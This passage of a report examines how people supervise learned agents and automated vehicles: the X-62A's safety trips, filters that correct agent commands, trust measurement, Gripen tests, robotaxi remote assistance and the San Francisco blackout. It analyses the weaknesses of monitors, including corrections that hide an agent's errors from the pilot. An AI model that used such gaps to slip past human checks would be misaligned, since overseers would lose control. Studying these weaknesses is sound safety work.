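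Some of the agents' flying was still surprising. To turn left, a pilot would normally bank left and pull back on the stick, which moves the nose towards the cockpit roof and so to the left. James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled an agent that instead banked right and pushed. Banking right made the jet's belly face left, so pushing the nose towards the belly also turned the jet left. But the push produced negative g, which lifted the crew out of their seats, and the turn developed into a dive.

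The maneuver was an automation surprise because the agent visibly banked the wrong way before turning in the expected direction. Someone expecting a left turn would have had only moments to decide whether the agent had failed or was making the turn in an odd way. Unlike a driver whose car suddenly swerves, the crew were better prepared than most operators and knew that a violent maneuver was coming.

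The participants said that Have Remy achieved its main aim of transferring agents from simplified simulations to a real jet. They weren't trying to measure how well the crew supervised the agents. In some scenarios, no manoeuvre could have avoided the missile.

### What a safety trip does

The X-62A's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, so the crew doesn't have to notice every dangerous movement. When the jet approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the jet to carry learned agents.

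The limits can include airspeed, roll rate, the forces on the aircraft and the angle at which its wings meet the air. Together they allow a smaller range of flight than an F-16 can safely manage, so the pilot has room to recover after the agent exceeds them.

This protection solves part of the takeover problem because the X-62A pilot receives a jet that the software is already steadying, whereas a driver often has to take over a failing car at the most difficult moment. Even so, Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot during ACE, told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting". He said that things still seem to be getting worse at first, so the pilot almost has to take a breath before they slowly improve.

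A safety pilot who didn't know how the protection behaves might reasonably grab the stick and interfere with the recovery. Safety pilots therefore have to learn the protection's behavior as well as the agent's. The protection is easier to learn because it stays the same from one agent to the next.

Gray said the school rated all these tests "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. That rating covers the agent, the safety trips and the pilot together, so it gives little reason to trust the same agent in an aircraft without the trips.

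The method may be hard to apply to other vehicles. Much of what keeps a jet safe at high altitude can be expressed as limits on its own motion. On a city street, however, 20 mph may be safe or reckless depending on whether a child is about to step into the road, which limits on the car's own motion cannot take into account.

### The 2023 dogfights

In 2023, ACE agents flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. The safety pilots could disengage the agent independently, but never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

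That is a good result for the agents and their safeguards, but it provides almost no evidence about how well a pilot can take over from a failing agent, because the pilots never had to intervene. Kohler also doesn't report how often the automatic safety trips disengaged an agent, which would have left the pilot no need to use the switch.

The programme also made only 21 test flights by Kohler's count, and not all of them were dogfights. If an agent had a 10% chance of needing rescue on each flight, there would still be about an 11% chance (0.9²¹) of completing all 21 without a rescue. The record therefore can't rule out a failure rate that would be unacceptable to any airline.

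According to Shield AI, the limits at which a run had to stop included an altitude below 10,000 feet and a distance of less than 1,000 feet between aircraft. A jet diving vertically at 600 mph takes about 11 seconds to lose 10,000 feet, although the pilot needs some of that time to pull out. Two jets closing head-on at a combined 1,200 mph cover 1,000 feet in 0.57 seconds. Altitude can therefore protect a crew that reacts slowly, but if the agent turned towards the other jet at the last moment, nobody would have time to notice and respond.

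Pilots contributed more through their feedback between flights than through the safety switch. Early on, they told Shield AI that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and suggested limiting its closing speed according to the distance to the target. Engineers added this constraint to the training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved at once. The company sometimes revised its agents between sorties, which fixed mistakes quickly but meant that safety pilots had to keep up with the changes.

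Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials withheld the agents' win rate for national security reasons but said the agents had performed well. According to a DARPA video, the jet never broke human pilots' safety norms. James Valpiani, then commandant of the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School, said there was no route to certifying an aircraft flown by machine learning. The jet could fly as an experiment because certified pilots and older software could overrule the agent.

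### Changing a command instead of ending the run

A safety trip ends the test even when a small correction would have kept the jet safe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) sets out safety requirements for run-time assurance that can make such corrections. It analyses a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", in which an RL agent would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter would check every command before it reached the controls.

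If the agent's command is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it chooses the safe command closest to what the agent wanted. In mathematical terms, it finds the command u that minimises

‖u_des − u‖²

subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i,

where u_des is the agent's desired command, x is the state of the aircraft and each BCᵢ is a barrier constraint. There is one constraint for each danger, such as hitting the lead aircraft or leaving the test area.

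To build a constraint, engineers define a margin h(x) that is positive when the aircraft is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The constraint is then

BC(x, u) = dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is how fast the margin would change under command u. The function α is zero at the boundary and grows with the margin. Far from danger, the aircraft may therefore use up its margin quickly. As it gets closer it must slow down, and at the boundary the margin may not shrink at all.

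Suppose the wingman flies directly behind the lead and must stay at least 500 feet away. If d is the gap in feet, the margin is h = d − 500. Let the command u be the closing speed in feet per second, so that dh/dt = −u, and let α(h) = 0.1h. The constraint becomes

u ≤ 0.1(d − 500).

The table shows what happens if the agent keeps asking to close at 60 feet per second.

| Gap (feet) | Agent's command (feet per second) | Fastest safe closing speed | Command sent to the aircraft |
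|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 1,100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 800 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 550 | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| 500 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 450 | 60 | −5 | −5 |

The filter does not intervene until the gap falls to 1,100 feet, then slows the approach more and more. In theory the wingman never gets as close as 500 feet. If a gust or a sensor error put it 450 feet away, the filter would make it back away.

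This example assumes that the aircraft can change speed instantly. A real one closing at 100 feet per second, and able to slow by 10 feet per second every second, needs v²/2a = 500 feet to stop closing. At a gap of 900 feet it still has 400 feet to spare, but it is already too late to stay outside the limit. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require a margin that accounts for what the aircraft can still do. Here that would be

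h = d − 500 − v²/2a,

which is −100 at this point and so correctly marks the state as unsafe.

A filter corrects the agent's commands more smoothly than a program that switches the agent off, such as the run-time assurance on the InnoCube satellite. But smooth corrections can hide the agent's errors from the pilot. An agent could command a dangerous closing speed for half a minute while the filter slowed the aircraft, and the pilot might see nothing wrong. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants, where automation hid a growing fault by compensating for it. Hobbs and colleagues include a status signal that shows the crew when the filter is intervening, but the pilot then has one more display to check.

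The filter also depends on accurate position data. If the lead aircraft reports the wrong location, the filter will calculate a safe distance from that location rather than from the aircraft itself.

### The safety pilot's part in Have Leash

Hobbs and colleagues plan three protections for the wingman. The filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside the test area. An envelope monitor, such as the X-62A's safety trips, takes control from the agent if the aircraft exceeds its flight limits. The safety pilot backs up both and handles dangers that neither covers.

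The turbulent jet wash behind the lead aircraft can make the wingman lose control if it stays there too long. The collision filter doesn't account for the wash, so a correction that prevents a collision could steer the wingman into it. The pilot must also watch that the wingman stays behind the lead's tail and low enough to keep the lead in sight. Engineers would train the agent to prefer these positions, but no software would enforce them. The analysis requires someone to tell the pilot about these limits, since a pilot could naturally assume that the filter covers every hazard of flying close to another jet.

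The team then asked how each command in the system could become dangerous, whether by being wrong, missing, early or late. For the safety pilot, they identified these cases:

| Unsafe action by the pilot | Possible cause | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a dangerous command | Illness, or physical stress from the agent's manoeuvres | Check health before the flight and end the run early if impaired |
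| Steers too close to the lead | Has lost sight of it | Keep it in sight, or intervene if it stays hidden too long |
| Takes over, but the command doesn't arrive | A fault between the pilot's controls and the aircraft | Two to four separate signal paths |
| Takes over too late | Distraction, or losing sight of the lead | End the run when distracted |
| Takes over too early | Doesn't know the limits of the automatic protection well enough | Review those limits before every test |

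The remedy for lateness, a rule telling people to stop when they are distracted, is the weakest. Distracted people often don't realise that they are distracted, so they can't reliably follow it. A second crew member is a better safeguard. Have Leash would have a test engineer on board to run the agent and a test conductor on the ground watching the aircraft's data, so with the safety pilot, at least three people would oversee one vehicle. Companies that run fleets want one person to oversee several vehicles.

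Have Remy also seems to justify the entry on physical stress. An agent can stay within every limit and still leave its supervisor less able to take over. Wang called his flight "extremely nauseating", and nausea probably slows a pilot down.

The early takeover matters because the engineers lose a test run and its data. A pilot who has seen an agent bank the wrong way has good reason to step in early, but the engineers need the pilot to wait so they can learn what the agent will do. Waiting is safer when the pilot knows exactly where the automatic protection begins, which is presumably why the remedy is to brief pilots on the limits rather than on the agent.

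In the Have Leash design, the pilot's command to take control passes through the envelope monitor, so a broken monitor could block both the automatic protection and the pilot's takeover. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the monitor to give the pilot control whenever it develops a fault. They also consider the risk that the monitor displays the wrong status, in which case the pilot may believe the agent is still flying and not realise that a human needs to take control.

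Have Leash was a plan that made generous assumptions. The flights would take place in daylight and clear weather, with scripted manoeuvres and no unrelated traffic nearby. The plan also assumed that someone in the air or on the ground would notice if conditions changed in ways the team had not foreseen.

### Measuring whether pilots trust the agent

ACE was partly a study of pilots, and DARPA's *ACE* lists measuring, calibrating, increasing and predicting human trust among the program's aims. Calibrating trust means matching it to what the agent can do. A pilot who trusts the agent too little takes over needlessly, and one who trusts it too much fails to take over in time.

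DARPA wanted an agent to handle the dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. Test pilots flew this arrangement in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. Researchers used cockpit sensors to record the pilots' physiological responses and looked for signs of whether they trusted the agent. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the researchers also measured where a pilot's head was pointing, because a pilot who keeps looking up from the battle display to check on the dogfight probably doesn't trust the agent.

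According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, SoarTech, which led the first phase, modeled the pilots' trust from these physiological data and the pilots' interactions with the system. The next step was to compare that trust with the agent's ability and adjust the trust where the two didn't match.

In the L-29, the agent generated commands and a safety pilot carried them out. This made the flights safer but the measurements harder to interpret, because the other pilot may have relaxed out of trust in the safety pilot, who could refuse a bad command, rather than in the agent. Signs of stress are also ambiguous, since a pilot's heart may race because the agent seems unreliable or because the jet is turning hard. Head direction shows where pilots look but, as with the Boeing 747 crews, not what they understand.

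DARPA also considered miles per disengagement, which self-driving car companies use. A briefing on trust hosted by the FAA (2022) says the measure verifies performance and builds trust, but also cites a RAND report for the view that miles alone aren't enough. The measure works poorly for dogfights because it has no finite value if nobody disengages the agent, and because a pilot who trusts the agent too much will improve the score by failing to intervene.

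In January 2023 the school used simulators to test how well pilots and agents were aligned, and DARPA planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. DARPA's announcement gives no results from the L-29 flights or the simulator tests, so it shows that researchers collected data on trust, but not whether pilots trusted the agents too much, too little or about right. Even if their trust was about right, that result would cover only test pilots, whose job is to assess unproven aircraft.

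*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) re-analysed earlier flight tests of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot to trace how the trust of those involved changed over time. Re-analysis saves the cost of new flights, but the original tests were designed to develop and demonstrate the autopilot, not to separate trust from other reasons for leaving it engaged.

### Centaur in the Gripen E

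In Sweden, an RL agent flew in a front-line type of fighter instead of a special test aircraft. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur, an agent built by the German company Helsing, flew in a Gripen E three times, beginning on 28 May 2025. On 3 June, Centaur faced a real Gripen D in simulated combat at distances too great for the opponents to see each other. The team varied the starting distances and speeds, and sometimes cut off Centaur's data from outside command systems.

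Accounts differ on whether the pilot or the agent flew the Gripen E. Saab says that the aircraft "gave control to Centaur", which manoeuvred by itself and cued the pilot to fire. Helsing (2025) describes "full machine control", with a safety pilot able to take back control at any time. But Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (2025) reports that a pilot followed the agent's commands and that the first two flights took place in a simulator.

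The difference matters for oversight because a pilot who carries out each command can refuse a bad one, while a pilot who watches the agent fly can object only after the aircraft has started to move. The companies' account is more likely to be correct because they ran the flights and agree with each other, though both have a product to promote. The firing cues may explain some of the confusion, since the pilot did act on the agent's prompts there.

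The Gripen E has a single seat, so its pilot couldn't leave monitoring the agent to a colleague, as an X-62A crew member can. Johan Segertoft of Saab said in TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) that the pilot remains the commander and that an agent frees "brain power" for other things. Freeing the pilot for other tasks is the commercial attraction, but it conflicts with the safety pilot's job, because people in Parasuraman's experiments monitored less well when they had other tasks.

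Long-range combat at least leaves more time than a dogfight, because the aircraft stay far apart. Saab also says the Gripen can fly with the software outside military test ranges. Neither company's announcement describes an automatic system like the X-62A's safety trips, so readers can't judge how much protection the pilot had from the agent's errors.

### Tests in 2026, with and without a pilot

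The X-62A flew again in April 2026. It made 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A parallel set of tests included new safety rules to keep an agent within limits that the user sets (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The Have Leash filter has a similar purpose, but Kohler doesn't describe how the new rules work.

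In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a more ordinary F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Engineers had added a kit that operates the flight controls without changing the jet's core software. The pilot monitors the agent and uses a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA plans to test multiple agents on several of these aircraft, which would provide much more flight experience than one X-62A can. The announcement doesn't mention an equivalent of the 200 safety trips.

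After Centaur, Saab switched to its own agents. In November, Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that these agents had controlled a Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios after training in simulation. Saab intends them to support pilots in the cockpit and to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed ones.

The US Air Force is already flying uncrewed jets and wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) described the YFQ-44A's first flight test, in October 2025, as semiautonomous. In July 2026, *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that an uncrewed fighter had fired a real air-to-air missile. Another type, the YFQ-48A, had completed its first fully autonomous flight by early October, according to *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully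 autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026). By December, four of the Air Force's uncrewed jets were taking part in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

"Autonomous" covers conventional software as well as learned policies, so these flights can't simply be counted as tests of RL agents, but they show how the human role is changing. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes a test in which an F-22 pilot gave an uncrewed jet high-level directives from the F-22's cockpit. A pilot in that position chooses what the uncrewed jet should do but has no stick to correct how it does it.

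Tests with a safety pilot on board are imperfect preparation for supervising an uncrewed aircraft from another jet. Hobbs and colleagues wanted the filter to keep manoeuvres within what a human body can withstand, but noted that an uncrewed aircraft wouldn't need that limit. Its agent could therefore fly in ways that no safety pilot has supervised. They also relied on the safety pilot to catch faulty sensor readings by looking out of the window, and a pilot in another jet may be too far away to see the aircraft.

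## What driverless fleets disclose about their remote staff

Robotaxi companies have already taken the operator out of the vehicle, and most of their remote staff can't steer it. The public knew little about what these people do until February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about them to seven US companies. Interiano (2026) replied for the driverless-truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* on 17 February, the same day as Waymo. Tesla answered last, on 26 March. The Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* gives the senator's conclusions and some figures that companies sent later.

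The letters cover staffing but not how the companies trained their software, so they can't show whether RL makes a car need more or less help.

### From the car's question to the agent's answer

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a lorry that is blocking its lane. If the car's software has low confidence about what to do, it sends a request to a pool of remote assistants, whom Waymo calls agents. According to Waymo's letter, it may do this even when its confidence is high enough to proceed. A matching system assigns the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the scene and might suggest a path around the lorry. Other requests are simpler, such as checking whether the car is empty or clean.

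While it waits for a reply, the car keeps driving and working on the problem. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent replies. Replies arrive on average within "a matter of seconds". The car compares each one with what its sensors now show, then uses it, delays acting on it or rejects it. In a video that Waymo cites, a car holds off on taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so.

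The agent then returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a different car in a different city. Agents therefore have to build situation awareness from nothing each time, and quickly, because Waymo measures their handling time as well as their accuracy.

Data takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's US centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres in the Philippines. A round trip from the Philippines therefore takes 0.2 seconds longer, which is little compared with the seconds an agent needs to read the scene and answer. If the agent takes five seconds, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 25 metres in that time. Markey's office treats the difference in latency as a safety risk, but acknowledges that no research has identified a latency at which remote assistance, as opposed to remote driving, becomes dangerous.

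Whether the car can reject an agent's answer matters more than the latency. All seven companies gave some assurance that their vehicles would not act on unsafe advice, but a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin after an agent gave it wrong information. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear, but it is much less able to check an agent's answer to a question its own software couldn't resolve.

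### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's remote staff can change a car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, and restart its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it, which Tesla says lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. Tesla's letter says in one place that they can take control only when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and in another that it must be at a standstill. Once they have control, software limits them to 10 mph.

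Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, but it says it has used this only in training.

A 10 mph limit makes crashes less severe, since a car at 10 mph has a ninth of the energy it has at 30 mph, but it doesn't prevent them. Electrek (2026) describes a crash in July 2025 in which a Tesla robotaxi wouldn't move forward and the safety monitor in the car asked for support. The remote operator took control, turned left, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. A third crash under remote control followed in Houston.

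Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that in the first two crashes the monitor was behind the wheel and there were no passengers. The monitors had a direct view of the obstacle but didn't prevent either crash. They may have assumed that the remote operator could see the obstacle too.

Markey had asked each company to describe any crash in which remote staff played a part. Tesla didn't answer that question in its letter, although both Austin crashes had already happened. The public learned of them in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions. A researcher counting entries in the federal database without reading the descriptions would still have missed the remote operators' part in them. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the January entry, which lists the automated driving system as engaged but describes a remote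 operator as having taken over. According to Electrek, the Houston report was the first of Tesla's 22 to list a remote operator in the driver field.

### Powers, places and shifts

The table combines the companies' letters with the later figures from Markey's office.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | Driving licence | Shift | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise the truck | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | 12 hours | Not given |
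| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | Michigan | US | 7 hours 45 minutes | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path, direct the car to stop safely | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | Not given | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | US | US | Not given | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas, California | US, held for at least 3 years | About 7.5 hours of active work | Not given |
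| Waymo | Advise, suggest a path | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | US or Philippine | About 9 hours | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | US | US | Not given | At worst 333 ms |

Markey's office objects that about half of Waymo's agents hold no US driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and leaves the most complex incidents to a US team. The job involves no driving, so a licence test is a weak measure of skill at it, but knowledge of local traffic law matters when an agent is asked about a school bus.

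Shift arrangements differ considerably between companies. May Mobility's staff take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and fill in a questionnaire beforehand about whether they are rested and sober. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts for three or four days in a row. Laboratory results on the vigilance decrement apply only loosely to these staff, because they mostly respond to requests rather than having to spot rare faults unprompted. Tiredness can still affect their judgement. Comparing error rates early and late in a shift would show whether 12 hours is too long, but none of the letters includes such figures.

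### Why 43 cars per agent is not a monitoring ratio

Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That makes roughly 43 cars per agent. (The same letter describes operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential.)

Waymo's agents don't watch any car continuously, so the ratio of 43 cars per agent doesn't mean that one person is watching 43 cars. At any time, some of the 3,000 cars are charging, parked or in a workshop. Some agents also belong to the team that handles collisions, police and towing, so they aren't always free to answer questions.

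Trips give a better idea of the workload. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 2,400 an hour on average, which is 34 an hour for each of the 70 agents on duty. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the agents could give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or 3.5 per trip. If it takes 10 seconds, they could give more than ten per trip. The staffing figure therefore doesn't show whether the cars need help several times on every trip or hardly ever.

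The ratio is also out of date. Waymo served six cities in February. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that by September it served 13 metropolitan areas and was not disclosing its fleet sizes.

### The missing request rate

Markey asked the companies how often people help their vehicles, and none gave a figure. His office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the refusals hide how far the cars depend on people. Without the rate, outsiders can't estimate neglect time, which they need to check a company's staffing with the fan-out formula.

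The companies say their vehicles can stay safe without an answer from remote staff. Aurora says that if nobody responds, its truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says a raw count of requests would be misleading, because its cars send requests even when they could proceed without help, and they usually resolve the question before staff answer. May Mobility points out that companies have no standard way to count remote sessions.

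The objection to raw counts is sound, because a car that requested confirmation at every roadworks would look worse than one that drove recklessly and never requested help. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led a person to change the vehicle's driving plan. The companies withheld that figure too, although it would exclude most of the needless requests. Trade secrecy, which Waymo and May Mobility also cite, may be a real commercial reason for withholding it, but is not evidence that the rate is low.

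Motional came closest to giving a trend. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 only about 6% did. These shares don't show whether remote interactions became less frequent overall. If there were 100 interactions per thousand miles in 2022 and the other kinds stayed at 10, the total would have fallen to about 11. But the share would also be 6% if there were still 100 interactions and 94 of them now concerned something else.

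Both sides can be partly right, because a vehicle may be able to stop safely without an answer from remote staff but still need one to continue its journey. The companies that criticize Markey mainly address safe stopping. In San Francisco, vehicles had already been unable to continue their journeys without an answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

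In a timeline for California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that traffic signals had begun to fail by noon and that its cars handled the failures for some hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests from the cars rose well above normal, and remote staff took longer to answer. Cars that had requested confirmation waited for it, some of them at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

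Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautions that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, and that only an expert review could establish whether a car had needed help.

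A backlog can form quickly. If each of the 829 cars sent one request at the same moment, each answer took 30 seconds, and all 70 agents did nothing else, the last car would wait almost six minutes. By then the first cars would have reached the next dark junction and might have sent another request.

The waiting also affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of fire crews, including the crew sent to the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The city thinks its count is far too low because staff were busy with the emergency.

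The cars had mostly done what their designers intended. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the incident an "operational management failure", not a software failure (Fortune, 2025). No remote agent could have fixed it by working faster. Somebody had to notice the growing queue and take cars off the road, and that didn't happen until almost an hour after requests surged.

According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, but an agent answering one question from one car may not be able to see which ones. Tesla's remote drivers could in principle move a car out of an ambulance's way, but they too would face a queue if hundreds of cars were stuck.

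Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This makes backlogs less likely because the cars make more decisions without a person. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can handle dark signals without help, but on that day they could still refer doubtful cases to an agent.

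The public got these figures slowly. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January a Waymo representative spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo released its totals three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it declined to say how long cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for its fleet. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes that hearing, but its claim that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled confuses the number of stops with the number of cars.

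### Removing the person on board

Tesla's remote staff watch a queue of help requests and can connect to a car only when software assigns them to it. In both Austin crashes, the safety monitor on board had asked for help. Once that monitor is gone, a request has to come from the car or a passenger. If the car doesn't detect its own mistake, only a passenger could notice it, and passengers have no duty to watch and may be asleep.

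Elon Musk announced the removal of monitors from Tesla's Austin robotaxis in January 2026. Seven months later, observations by an independent tracking website suggested that the city's fleet had become fully driverless, according to the Chinese news report *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (IT之家, 2026). Tesla said on 3 September that its robotaxis had driven more than a million miles without monitors, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). A million miles is enough to reveal frequent minor crashes but too few to tell us much about fatal ones, since American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles.

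The protection a human monitor provides depends on how well people watch. To study this, researchers have filmed ordinary owners and volunteers on normal trips, without staging hazards, in what are called naturalistic studies. Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT (2021) analysed where drivers looked around the time they switched off Tesla's Autopilot on highways, in 290 cases. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time, and 22% of their glances downwards or at the centre screen lasted over two seconds. They didn't make up for this with longer looks at the road.

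Habits also change with experience, which a single simulator session can't capture. Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety lent 20 drivers cars with different kinds of driver assistance for four weeks. By the end, drivers whose system both steered and controlled speed were more than twice as likely to take both hands off the wheel or use a phone as they were at the beginning.

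Neither study shows that looking away caused crashes, and drivers may choose quiet stretches of road to do it. The participants are also a poor match for safety monitors, who are at work and may be on camera. But the results make it unlikely that a person in the seat watches the road as steadily as the rules for supervised automation assume. A company that removes that person loses an imperfect safeguard and has to replace it with a car that detects its own failures.

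### Pavement robots and delivery drones

Small, slow robots allow many more vehicles per operator, because they can usually stop without endangering anyone. After two years of service, Woowa Brothers' delivery robots in Seoul covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, and one operator could supervise more than 20 of them, up from two or three at the start. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, takes these figures from a Korea Times report of the company's own tally.

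On a one-kilometre delivery, the remaining 0.8% is 8 metres, about the width of a small street. Measuring by distance also understates how much the robots need help, because a robot that waits ten minutes for help with a stuck wheel covers no distance while it waits. The time operators spend on each delivery would be a better measure of their work.

Interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of the original number. If each intervention took as long as before and deliveries were equally frequent, the fan-out formula would give a limit of between 9 and 17 robots per operator, up from two or three. The reported figure of more than 20 suggests that interventions also became shorter, or that the first operators had time to spare.

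Serve Robotics, an American company with more than 2,000 delivery robots, has replaced hand-written navigation rules with a single learned policy. Rojas reports that supervisors then intervened a third less often, and that robots moved over 50% faster in crowded places. Whether this lightened the supervisors' work depends on how the company measured the intervention rate. If interventions fell by a third per kilometre and the robots travelled 50% farther per hour, supervisors would have as many interventions per hour as before (⅔ × 1.5 = 1).

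The ratios can be even higher for delivery drones, as in the simulation where each of Wing's pilots supervised about 76. Letting pilots redirect individual drones would give them more to do, so a company that allowed it might need more pilots.

### What the companies' records leave out

A log of requests omits failures that vehicles don't report. If a learned policy confidently misreads a scene, the trip looks uneventful in the log, and outsiders usually learn of the mistake only through a crash, a complaint or a video.

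The records also contain little about the quality of the help. Waymo logs every exchange and audits samples. In 2025 it had the certification company TÜV SÜD spend several days auditing one of its centres, and TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's practice fitted an industry standard for remote assistance. Waymo's letter doesn't include how often agents gave wrong answers, or how many of those answers the cars rejected. The number rejected would be the best test of the companies' main safety claim.

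New laws might fill some of the gaps. The AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Markey (2026) announced in January, would make companies report their mileage and unplanned stoppages. A House bill from July would set national standards for keeping driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Markey has also promised a bill on the location, latency and qualifications of remote staff. Stoppage counts would have helped San Francisco understand what happened during its power cut, but they would miss a car that drives past a school bus because remote staff gave it a wrong answer.

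## What accident investigations found about the person in charge

After a serious accident, official investigators can obtain much of what company records leave out, such as cockpit recordings, video of the operator and evidence of decisions managers made months earlier. The automation in the cases below ranged from conventional autopilots to partly learned software in cars, and none of the official findings attributes an accident to RL. The cases are mainly evidence about people and what designers expected of them.

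### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The captain was resting, which left two co-pilots to fly by hand.

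The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. It hit the water roughly three and a half minutes later.

The crew could still see the aircraft's pitch and engine power, and keeping both roughly unchanged would have kept the aircraft safe until the speed readings returned. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the BEA found that the crew never identified the stall. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling, and he couldn't work out what had happened either.

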